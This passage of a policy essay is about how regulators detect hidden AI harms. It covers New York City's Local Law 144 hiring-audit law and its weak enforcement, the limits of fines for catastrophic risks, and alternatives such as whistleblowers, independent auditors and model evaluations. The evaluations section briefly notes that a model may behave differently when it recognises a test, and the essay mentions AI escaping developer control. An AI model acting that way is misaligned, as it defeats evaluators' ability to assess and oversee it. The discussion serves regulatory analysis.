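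This problem can be hard to see in raw complaint numbers. Raval's *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (2019) found more complaints per person in heavily Black areas, but the earlier paper estimated that these areas experienced over three times as much fraud as areas with few Black residents. The higher complaint rate therefore doesn't show that people there report fraud readily. Raval proposed giving complaints from majority-Black areas about double weight. A regulator could do the same when choosing AI scams to investigate, but weighting can't help if nobody complains.

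### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest test so far of how a complaint-driven regulator deals with hidden AI harm. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that assesses candidates for jobs or promotion. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the employer's main duties:

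- An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results.
- At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city about it and what it will assess.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

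The law also leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers using the same software could have different duties.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did in the first months. Its 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

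This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, and others may have sent notices by email or put the audit somewhere hard to find. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer had to publish one, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) later searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found only 116.

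Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them. A single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.5 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

DCWP's then commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The state comptroller counted two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Employers that ignore the law completely are the hardest to report, because DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never sent a notice.

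Even people who knew what to report had trouble reporting it. When the comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

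In an audit published in December 2025, the comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the bias auditor's independence and the data used. DCWP had largely failed to use its own investigation procedures or the city's technology office. Mayuga had admitted that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

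DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance because all 32 companies had published audits, and the worst offenders would have published nothing. DCWP accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

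Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have investigated more actively. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say the law allows proactive enforcement. The second reading seems more plausible, since DCWP picked the 32 companies from published research rather than from complaints. But this is limited evidence, because reading public documents takes much less legal power than demanding private ones.

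Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given the agency more money, staff and technical expertise, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A new data division helped DCWP recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers (Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*). Similar analysis could find biased hiring software if DCWP can get the employers' records. There is perhaps a 50% chance that DCWP will publicly announce a penalty under Local Law 144 by the end of 2027.

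California may have the same problem with its privacy regulations, because businesses will often be the first to decide whether their software is covered. Colorado's broader law leaves employers less room to argue that it doesn't apply. The AI Act lets some companies treat a system on its high-risk list as exempt, but they have to document their reasons, so a regulator can at least ask to see them. New York's law doesn't require this documentation.

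### Catastrophic risks

Biased hiring software can harm people for years before a regulator acts, but the regulator can still stop it and compensate some of the people harmed. That may be impossible if an AI system helps someone release a dangerous virus or escapes its developer's control.

Fines are also poorly suited to deterring very large harms. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that the threat of damages fails when the harm exceeds what the offender owns. Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing €10 trillion, an expected harm of €10 billion a year. A company worth €100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only €100 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. With a maximum fine of €600 million, as for the model provider with €20 billion in turnover, the expected fine is at most €600,000 a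 year. The company's owners and staff may care about more than money, but the fine gives them little extra reason to be careful.

Lawmakers have partly dealt with this by requiring precautions, which lets regulators act before a disaster. A developer can break the AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act without hurting anyone, for example by failing to report a serious incident.

Regulators may find it hard to prove that a published safety plan is inadequate, because the developer knows the model better than they do and the event the plan is meant to prevent has never happened. There is perhaps a 25% chance that the AI Office or a US state will penalise a frontier developer by the end of 2028 for inadequate risk assessment or safeguards, rather than for missing or misdescribed ones. Models that a company uses only internally may fall outside the AI Act entirely.

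Smaller incidents may give some warning, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but not every catastrophic risk is likely to produce a smaller incident first. Someone planning a biological attack, for instance, has good reason to keep early failures secret.

### Substitutes for complaints

Regulators have four main ways to learn about hidden harms without waiting for victims.

Incident reports reach a regulator quickest, because the company already has the facts. They work only if the company notices the problem and decides that it is reportable. A company that monitors its models closely will find more to report than one that doesn't, and can be penalized for it. US aviation deals with part of this problem by rewarding reports. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, collects reports of near misses, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An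 AI regulator could do the same for minor incidents, but waiving the penalty for an attack on another company would be hard to defend.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided not to report. The workplace surveys suggest that few will come forward if they fear retaliation, so the AI Office's anonymous channel is a sensible precaution. In US financial markets, the SEC offers a stronger incentive by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million.

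Some AI researchers are willing to speak. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York's city council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026)). But a regulator needs more than a general warning to open a case. Someone has to identify the test that a company skipped or the incident it concealed.

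Audit results depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Under New York's rules, the employer arranges the audit, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of changing how auditors are chosen and paid in a field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. The experiment assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI laws could adopt the same three changes, though repeating an evaluation of an AI model is much harder than checking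 a smokestack reading.

A regulator can also evaluate the model itself, as the AI Office may do. This is the best substitute for risks such as help with biological weapons, because it doesn't depend on a victim or on the company's honesty. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and an evaluation can't show how well a company protects its computers. Evaluations also require specialists, and the AI Office has few. To evaluate a model used only inside a company, regulators would first have to know that it exists.

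### Compliance without fines

The main objection to this analysis is that penalties are a poor measure of what a law achieves, since a law that every company obeyed would produce no fines. Companies may obey because their lawyers tell them to, their customers insist on it, or they fear being among the few that are penalised.

GDPR provides good evidence for this. Martin Degeling and colleagues (2019) monitored more than 6,500 popular websites in the EU around the date it took effect. Nearly three-quarters of those with a privacy policy updated it, and the share of sites showing a cookie notice rose by 16 percentage points to 62%. Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing company and estimated that GDPR led EU firms to store 26% less data than comparable US firms and do 15% less computing. Very few of those firms can have been fined. These estimates don't show whether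 firms stopped unlawful uses, and some may have cut back on lawful ones because compliance had become expensive.

Other changes were superficial or temporary. Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that only 11.8% of the cookie notices they examined on 680 popular UK websites met minimum legal requirements. Most sites had a notice, but many made refusing harder than accepting or treated continued browsing as consent. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that a week after GDPR took effect, the more than 27,000 websites they studied used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely. This suggests that companies respond to the enforcement they expect as well as to the law itself.

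Many companies also break some laws because the penalties are weak. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, calculated that a typical US employer may gain from illegally firing a union organiser even if this lowers the chance of unionisation by only 0.15% to 2%. GDPR's maximum fines are far higher than the penalties under US labour law or Local Law 144, which may explain why companies took GDPR more seriously.

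Publicity can put pressure on companies too. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has published complaints about banks since 2013. Dou and Roh's *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* found that mortgage applications then fell more at banks with more complaints, especially where borrowers had more lenders to choose from. Chatbot companies might respond to similar pressure, since users can switch easily. But job applicants can't choose which software an employer uses, and most will never know its name.

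The objection is therefore strongest for AI duties that are clear, cheap and visible from outside. Most established companies will probably label their chatbots, publish summaries of their training data and post safety plans without being fined. Large companies may also make some changes that outsiders can't see, as they did with data storage, particularly if the maximum fine is high and their lawyers agree on what the law requires.

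The incentive to comply is much weaker for bias testing that an employer can decide it doesn't need, and for expensive safety work that delays a new model. A developer can publish a convincing safety plan and still cut short the tests it describes. Employees or an evaluator with access to the company's records could discover this, but the public couldn't tell from the plan.
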